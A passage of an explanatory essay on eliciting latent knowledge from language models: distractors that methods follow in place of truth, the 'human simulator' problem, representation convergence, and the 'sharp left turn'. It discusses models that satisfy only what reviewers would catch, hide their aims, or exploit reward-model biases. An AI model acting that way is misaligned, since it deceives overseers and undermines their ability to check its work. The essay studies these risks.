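Other labels seem to teach the model a skill or knowledge. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training data from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, finetuning on correct labels gained around ten points. The low-compute self-labeling methods mostly gained nothing, and some fell to near chance. The researchers conclude that larger finetuning runs probably teach the model something new. They didn't test ICM at this size.

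### When something else stands out more

The standard datasets are also easy because nothing in them competes strongly with the right answer. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, built datasets where something does. They compared several kinds of method, mainly on the pretrained Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters:

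- Prompts with no examples, with randomly labeled examples, or with bootstrapped labels.
- Label-free probes, including CCS and the top principal component.
- A probe trained on correct labels for an easy task, comparing numbers, in the hope that it would carry over to harder ones.
- Probes that combine easy labels with a label-free search, and *ensembles* that combine the scores of 128 or 256 probes.

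They used bootstrapped prompting, which takes less compute, in place of ICM. For each label-free probe, they chose whichever end of its direction gave better results, as in the original CCS tests, so the scores may overstate how well these probes work.

For the first dataset, they paired a correct and an incorrect solution to each GSM8K problem and asked which was more correct. They then added one of three distractions, each tied to a randomly chosen solution. In the first version, the prompt included the sentence "I'm not sure, but a professor said the answer is", followed by that solution's answer. In the second, the solution had extra exclamation marks and other punctuation. In the third, it was written in the past or future tense.

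The professor's opinion reduced most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy when the distraction was punctuation, and within 2 when it was tense. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion is more salient to the model than the other distractions. It is also the distraction closest to the human simulator, since it offers a person's belief in place of the correct answer. The opinion may have been a reasonable cue to use, because outside this dataset, professors are usually right about grade-school math.

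The next dataset needed no added distractions because it contained real political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, each labeled for whether it was factually correct and whether it leaned left. The two labels were uncorrelated. When the prompt asked about political leaning, every method's answers matched the leaning labels better than the factual ones. When the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, the answers from all methods except ensembles of principal components still matched the leaning labels better.

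An 8-billion-parameter model may lack the knowledge to judge whether a particular politician's claim was true, which would explain its poor factual accuracy. In that case, its answers should ideally be close to guesses, but they followed a different feature from the one specified in the prompt. A supervisor who saw only the labels might find them confident and consistent and think the method had worked.

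Similarly, when the prompt asked whether a comment from a news site was sexually explicit, nearly every method's answers matched the toxicity labels about as well as the labels for sexual explicitness, or better. Bootstrapped prompting was the exception, but it had failed on the political statements like most of the other methods, so no single method was reliable on both datasets.

When the data mixed mathematics with political value judgments, every method was about as confident about the value judgments as about the mathematics. The team's summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), reports that bootstrapped prompting ended up marking all the politically liberal answers correct. Unbalanced training data sometimes did little harm, but when at least 99% of the computer commands in the training data were safe, only the probe trained on easy labels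 reliably ranked safe commands above malicious ones, and only with the 70-billion-parameter model.

### Combining candidates and adding easy labels

Burns had hoped that researchers could list several truth-like features and use a few labels to choose among them. Canavan and colleagues tested a similar idea. They took the first 128 or 256 principal components as candidates and weighted each by how well it separated true from false on the number comparisons, where people know the answers. They also tried weighting each candidate by whether it agreed with the rest of the ensemble, which needs no labels.

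The weights based on easy labels depend on each candidate's AUROC:

weight ∝ e^((AUROC − 0.5)/0.1)

A candidate with an AUROC of 0.9 on the easy task gets e⁴, or about 55, times the weight of one that performs at chance. But if the other 127 candidates all perform at chance, the good one has only about 30% of the total weight. The method gives promising candidates more weight without selecting a single one. A candidate that works well for comparing numbers could also be the wrong one for political claims.

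Ensembles helped on some datasets. Ensembles built from principal components were the only methods that didn't follow political leaning when the prompt asked for facts, but they still followed toxicity in the news comments. Combining CCS with easy labels didn't solve the problem either. In early tests on the altered math problems, using easy labels from more datasets gave results similar to using the number comparisons alone. Cluster normalization, which had removed distractions like "Banana" from label-free probes, didn't appreciably help against the professor's opinion.

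Easy labels helped in some cases but didn't reliably identify the right concept on hard questions. This may be partly because number comparisons have so little in common with political claims. Labels from easier political claims might have worked better, since they could at least have ruled out political leaning as the intended concept.

### What this implies for weak labels

Canavan and colleagues state that they didn't test any finetuning or weak-to-strong methods. Their results therefore don't show that a student trained on weak labels would follow the professor or the political leaning. Weak labels come from the hard task itself, so they carry information about which feature the supervisor means, even when many are wrong.

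Suppose a supervisor gets 75% of the math problems right and her mistakes have nothing to do with the professor. The rule "choose the correct solution" matches 75% of her labels, while "choose the professor's answer" matches only 50%. If both rules are calibrated, each label favors the correct rule by about 0.13 nats on average. A hundred labels favor it by around 13 nats, or odds of several hundred thousand to one. If the student can recognize correct solutions, that evidence should overcome a fairly strong preference for the professor.

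But suppose the supervisor also reads the professor's opinion and gives it some weight. The supervisor is right 90% of the time when the professor is right and 40% of the time when the professor is wrong. Since the professor is right half the time, the supervisor is right on 65% of the problems overall, but her labels agree with the professor on 75%. The professor's answer therefore fits her labels better than the correct answer does, and collecting more labels strengthens the evidence for the professor's answer.

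OpenAI's experiment with the supervisor's answer in the prompt was an extreme case of this. Human supervisors probably won't be misled by punctuation, but many will trust a professor, and their political leanings may affect which statements they accept as factual. If so, their labels would be least useful for ruling out the features that most distracted these models.

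## Whether human intent stays salient when a model's concepts exceed human ones

In every experiment so far, people already had the intended concept. They knew what it meant for a review to be positive or a sum to be correct, and had written a great deal about both. A model that surpasses its supervisors might also make distinctions they have never thought of. It is then less clear that "what the supervisor meant" is still one of the model's concepts, or that training would favor it.

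### Three ways to outgrow a supervisor

A model's understanding can go beyond its supervisor's in at least three ways:

- It applies a human concept to harder instances. "This program has no memory errors" means the same thing for ten lines of code as for a million, but no person can check the million.
- It splits a human concept into finer ones that agree on all the labeled examples.
- It uses concepts that have no human counterpart, so nobody could label examples of them.

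The salience account works best for harder instances, because the labels still fit a single concept. It works less well for splitting, where the labels fit more than one. Suppose a security reviewer labels 10,000 short programs as safe or unsafe without making a mistake. Her labels fit "no flaw" and "no flaw a reviewer would find" equally well. A model trained on them then judges 1,000 much longer programs. Of these, 200 have flaws, and a reviewer would find the flaws in only 120. The two concepts give different labels for the other 80, and a model that learned "no flaw a reviewer would find" would label them all safe.

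More labels for short programs wouldn't help distinguish the two concepts. Each label would be equally probable under both, so the evidence would still favor neither, and the result would depend only on the model's prior.

So far this is the problem of the human simulator, but a very capable model could split "safe" in many other ways. It might distinguish programs that are safe if the processor works as its manual describes from those that are safe on the processors people actually use. It might also distinguish flaws that someone could exploit today from those that would take ten more years of mathematics to exploit. If there are ten such yes-or-no distinctions, and none of them affects the labeled programs, "safe" could mean any of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, things. Choosing one takes ten bits of information, which would have to come from programs where the distinctions matter.

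The reviewer may not have meant any one of the 1,024. Before 2018, few programmers had reason to ask whether a program leaked secrets through the processor's predictions of which instruction would come next. That year, researchers disclosed the Spectre attacks, which exploit those predictions, and programs that reviewers had considered safe turned out to be vulnerable. Most reviewers would probably say these programs had been unsafe all along. So people can sometimes settle what they meant, but only after someone explains the new distinction to them.

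Burns and colleagues base their plan for superhuman models partly on the assumption that the model will have some concept, such as honesty, that extends beyond present human understanding in a way people would endorse if they understood everything the model does. They also assume that this concept will be natural enough to the model for training to bring it out. They don't claim that either assumption is true by default.

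### Taking the answers out of pretraining

Pretraining leakage makes it hard to tell how well the usual experiments' results apply to models whose concepts exceed human ones. As Burns and colleagues point out, a future model might acquire superhuman knowledge through reinforcement learning, or by finding patterns that nobody had described. It would then have seen no statement of that knowledge, and weak labels might be less effective at eliciting it.

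Their AlexNet experiment avoided the leakage because its students were pretrained without labels, using DINO, which trains a network to give similar outputs for different crops of the same picture. AlexNet labeled 40,000 photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 classes. The team froze each student, trained a linear probe on its activations using AlexNet's labels, and tested the probe on another 10,000 photographs.

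The stronger student recovered about 42% of the gap between AlexNet and its own ceiling. Weak labels can therefore elicit an ability that no one demonstrated in the model's training data. This result is good evidence that leakage doesn't explain the whole effect.

The ImageNet experiment is much weaker evidence about concepts that exceed human ones, because its 1,000 classes are ordinary human categories, such as breeds of dog. People collected the photographs by searching for those categories, and DINO learned from the same photographs without the labels, so human concepts still shaped the students' training data. Human labels also served as the correct answers, so a student that had found a better way to sort the pictures would have lost points.

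### Predicting something people can't judge

Wen and colleagues looked for a task on which language models are much better than people. They took pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which was more likely to be the man's. They chose this task because researchers already use the dataset to study fairness, and they say they aren't trying to improve such predictions. The bloggers had reported their own gender, so the answer key didn't depend on anyone's guesses.

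Five annotators were right on 60% of 100 test pairs, a figure that chance could move by about ten points in either direction. Llama models finetuned on correct labels reached 80.5%, and those finetuned on labels they had produced themselves through internal coherence maximization reached 79.7%. The human labels were much less useful. The annotators got only 53.8% of the 48 training pairs right, and putting their labels in a prompt failed to bring out the model's full ability.

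Here a model applied a human concept successfully where human judgment is close to guessing, which supports the optimistic view of harder instances. But the question named the concept, and everyone agrees on what a correct answer would be. The models used the evidence better than people did to apply the same concept, probably by combining many faint patterns in word choice. The test material may also have leaked into Llama's pretraining data, which the researchers couldn't inspect.

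### Training on easy examples

If people can label only easy examples, they need the model to carry the concept over to hard ones. Chess allows a clean test of this because every puzzle on Lichess has a difficulty rating, based on how often players of different strengths solve it. Burns and colleagues found that training on easy puzzles, with a maximum rating that they varied from 800 to 1300, gave no improvement on puzzles rated 2000 or higher.

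However, the models generally improved on puzzles somewhat harder than those they had trained on, often up to a rating of 1500 or more, and got worse only on the hardest.

The paper's two sample puzzles suggest one way this could happen. The solution to the easy one, rated 695, is a capture that gives check, while the solution to the hard one, rated 2253, is a queen move that neither captures nor checks. If many easy puzzles have such forceful solutions, then "play the best move" and "play the most forceful move" both fit most of the training data, and the forceful move is easier to find. In that case, the model would have learned to play forceful moves, which are only part of the intended concept. Two puzzles aren't enough to establish this, and the team didn't test it. The ratings also measure what people find difficult, which may differ from what models find difficult.

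Language tasks gave better results. Their datasets have no difficulty ratings, so the team defined a question's difficulty as the size of the smallest model that answered it correctly along with every larger model. If four models of increasing size answered right, wrong, right and right, the difficulty was the size of the third model. The training sets were the same size and had only correct labels, so they differed only in difficulty. Large models trained on easy questions often did well on the full test set, although including harder questions generally raised accuracy.

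The team also tried to estimate how hard questions are for people by asking GPT-4 which of two questions was easier. In preliminary tests, models trained on the easiest 30% or 50% of questions generalized well to the rest. But GPT-4 tended to rate long questions as harder, even though the extra context may make them easier for a small model, so some of the questions rated as hard may not have been hard.

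### Why human concepts might last

The main theoretical reason to expect a more capable model to keep human concepts is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which lay behind Wentworth's early argument about trees and human values and which he stated more fully in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (2021). A liter of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but predicting how hard it will push on a piston takes little more than its temperature and pressure. Wentworth proposes that most of the physical world has equally brief summaries of the information that matters at a distance, and that very different kinds of mind will learn roughly the same summaries, which are also the concepts people use.

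If he is right, human concepts reflect how the world is organized more than the limits of human brains, and a smarter model would have the same reasons to use them. In slides titled *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he adds that something like this must be true fairly often for science to work as it does.

For the code reviewer, this is partly reassuring. A flaw can have distant effects when an attacker exploits it, whether or not a reviewer would have found it, so representing "no flaw" helps any model that predicts what happens to software. But what reviewers find also has distant effects, on bug reports, software updates and what people write about them. The hypothesis therefore predicts that a model will have both concepts, "no flaw" and "no flaw a reviewer would find", and doesn't determine which one training on the labels will select.

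A reader commenting on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* objects that languages, cultures and academic fields develop different abstractions, even though human brains are nearly identical. An artificial mind would probably differ from a human one far more than two people's minds differ. The hypothesis is also more plausible for the things people care about, such as trees and other people, than for human values themselves.

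It also does not limit a model to human concepts. A model could keep all of ours and add thousands of others, some of which might fit a supervisor's labels just as well.

### Whether models converge

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed and tested the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, that neural networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they improve, even if some learn from text and others from images. If all good models converge on one representation of the world that includes human concepts, more capable models should still have those concepts.

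Their main evidence came from 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten others that an image model represented most similarly. They then found the ten captions that a language model represented most similarly to the picture's own caption, and counted how many of those captions belonged to the ten similar pictures. Three matches would give a score of 0.3, while chance would give about 0.01. Language models that were better at predicting text had higher average scores.

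Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some of the apparent convergence came from the models' size. Measures that compare the overall layout of two sets of activations show some similarity even between unrelated sets when there are few items and many numbers per item. Larger models have more numbers per item. They also have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match between any two layers, so larger models are more likely to score high by chance.

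To correct for both effects, the team shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the pictures, then measured the similarity again. Repeating this many times gave a threshold that unrelated data would rarely exceed. They set scores below the threshold to zero and rescaled the rest:

calibrated score = (observed − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

An observed score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30, for example, becomes 0.10/0.70, or about 0.14.

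Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of image and language models. It lowered the correlation between a standard measure of overall layout and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for matching neighbors stayed near 0.85. More capable models therefore agreed more about which items belong close together, but not about how far apart they are. The team proposes a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis that claims convergence only for neighbors.

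Even that agreement may be rather coarse, according to *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026). In a collection of 1,024 pictures, a car's nearest neighbors may just be the other vehicles in it. With millions of pictures, an image model can find cars in the same pose, while a language model finds captions about the same model of car. As the team enlarged the collection from 1,024 to 15 million pictures, the overlap between the image model's ten nearest neighbors and the language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008. For two image models or two language models, the overlap stayed between 0.35 and 0.62 in the large collections.

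The overlap between images and text held steady when the team compared the nearest 1% of the collection instead of the nearest ten items. The models evidently agree on broad categories but organize the details differently. Better language models didn't close the gap. Among the most recent of the 55 the team tested, higher scores on reasoning tests no longer predicted closer agreement with image models, though scores on tests closer to next-word prediction still partly did. Longer captions helped, but the improvement leveled off at 100 to 250 words.

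This coarse agreement wouldn't be enough for the code reviewer. She and the model could agree about nearly every program they had both seen and still differ on what counts as "safe" in cases that only the model understands.

The comparison between images and text may be too pessimistic, though, because a photograph contains details that no caption mentions. Language models from different families ranked the similarity of captions within a single image class almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. But they all learned from human writing, so this is weak evidence about a model that learns mostly from something else.

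In *From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026), Shi, Han and colleagues argue that these studies disagree because they use different criteria for alignment, which fit together in one mathematical structure. They also find that the training procedure and objective determine which criteria independently trained models reliably meet. If that holds more generally, the similarity among today's models could change when developers change how they train them.

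*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also notes that there is no consensus on what the models would be converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that finding similar structures in different models isn't enough to establish what those structures represent. It relates this difficulty to what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If something in a frog's brain responds to both flies and small black pellets, it could represent "fly" or "fly or pellet".

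The two versions of "safe" pose the same problem. A feature that is active both for safe programs and for programs whose flaws nobody would notice could represent safety, which the model sometimes misjudges, or it could represent what reviewers would accept. A hundred models with this feature would agree perfectly, but that wouldn't show which of the two the feature represents.

### Concepts that grandmasters had to learn

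Chess also provides the clearest example of a system with concepts that people lacked. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned by playing against itself, without any human games. Thomas McGrath and colleagues reported in 2022 that it had still learned to represent many concepts that human players use. The natural abstraction hypothesis would predict this result, and pretraining leakage can't explain it.

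In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero's activations for directions that corresponded to new chess concepts. They kept the concepts that another network could learn from examples and that didn't seem to be present in human games already. Four top grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts and studied AlphaZero's solutions. All four did better on the further positions they tried afterward.

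These concepts were beyond what the players already knew but within what they could learn. This is encouraging, because a supervisor who can learn a model's new distinctions can also say which of them she cares about. But the researchers selected concepts that were teachable, so the study can't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts can't be taught. Practice may also account for some of the players' improvement.

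AlphaZero is weaker evidence about human intent, because the rules of chess define winning. Self-play kept rewarding wins however strange its concepts became. In most cases that worry alignment researchers, people have to convey the goal through their labels, and there is no objective test like checkmate to correct a model that misunderstands them.

### Accuracy and human similarity

Human concepts could also become less prominent in a model without disappearing. In 2022, Thomas Fel and colleagues compared 84 image classifiers with people by measuring which parts of a picture each relied on to recognize an object. The most accurate recent networks relied on features less like the ones people use. But when the researchers trained networks to use the same parts of pictures as people, the networks became both more humanlike and more accurate.

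Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues got a different result the same year, using judgments of similarity. They showed people three pictures of objects, asked which was the odd one out, and checked whether a network's activations implied the same choice. The network's size and architecture had almost no effect on how well it agreed with people, while its training data and objective mattered much more. A linear transformation fitted to one set of human judgments also improved agreement on two other sets.

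So greater accuracy doesn't reliably move a network toward human judgments or away from them. The linear transformation only changed the weight given to the networks' existing features, so the information needed to judge similarity as people do was already present but not prominent, just as truth was in the label-free searches that found "Banana" instead. These image networks date from 2022, and language models learn much more directly from what people say, so their representations may stay closer to human ones.

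### When capability outgrows its training

A more pessimistic argument concerns models whose abilities keep growing after training has shaped their aims. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, called this the "sharp left turn" in 2022. He expects that an AI system's abilities will at some point generalize far beyond its training situations, but that its good behavior won't.

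The argument depends on a difference between beliefs and aims. When a model has a wrong belief about engineering, its designs fail, which gives it a reason to change the belief. But its plans can succeed even if it has a slightly wrong idea of what it should be trying to do, so only a person who notices the error can correct it. People may not notice the error once the model works on problems they can't judge.

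As with the human simulator, the problem can arise even when the model represents people accurately. The model could predict exactly what the code reviewer would say if she understood everything it has learned about the processor, and still apply a different version of "safe".

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, described a more specific route in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (late 2025). He thinks a modest amount of reinforcement learning mostly brings out one of the characters, or *personas*, that a model learned to imitate in pretraining. This is close to the salience account, since training selects from existing possibilities. At the time, he thought developers were still largely in this situation and people could still check models' work by reading it.

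He expects this to change if developers do enough reinforcement learning on long tasks, such as running a business. This training rewards acquiring money and influence, and could produce an agent with long-term goals of its own instead of a character from pretraining. At the start of 2024, he put the chance that this would cause a catastrophic problem at 20–25%. He still considers it the most worrying possibility, although he says developers had not yet done enough of this training to test it.

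Even without new goals, greater capability may change which persona training selects. Hubinger imagines a model that can imitate either AIs from fiction or its own best guess at how a real superintelligence would behave. A weak model is bad at imitating a superintelligence, so training on difficult tasks favors a fictional character. A stronger model can imitate one well, so training may start to favor the superintelligence. People have written a lot about fictional AIs, good and bad, and would recognize much of what such a character did. They would have far less idea what to expect from the model's imagined superintelligence, which could also be much better at hiding its aims.

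One remedy Hubinger suggests is to make the intended behavior more prominent before reinforcement learning begins. In an earlier experiment, researchers trained a model on invented documents about AI systems that exploit the biases of reward models. They then trained it to show some of the behaviors the documents described, and it began to show others that they hadn't trained. To do the same with good traits, developers would teach the model a detailed description of an aligned AI, train it on the traits that are easiest to check, and hope that it also develops the rest. Generative finetuning may have helped reward modeling in a similar way.

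That could help with traits that people can describe but can't easily check. It would help less with the 1,024 versions of "safe", since an author can explain the word only as precisely as they understand it. The documents could instead describe a model that stops to ask when it finds a distinction its supervisors haven't considered. The supervisors would then depend on the model to notice which distinctions matter to them and to explain those distinctions well enough for them to choose.
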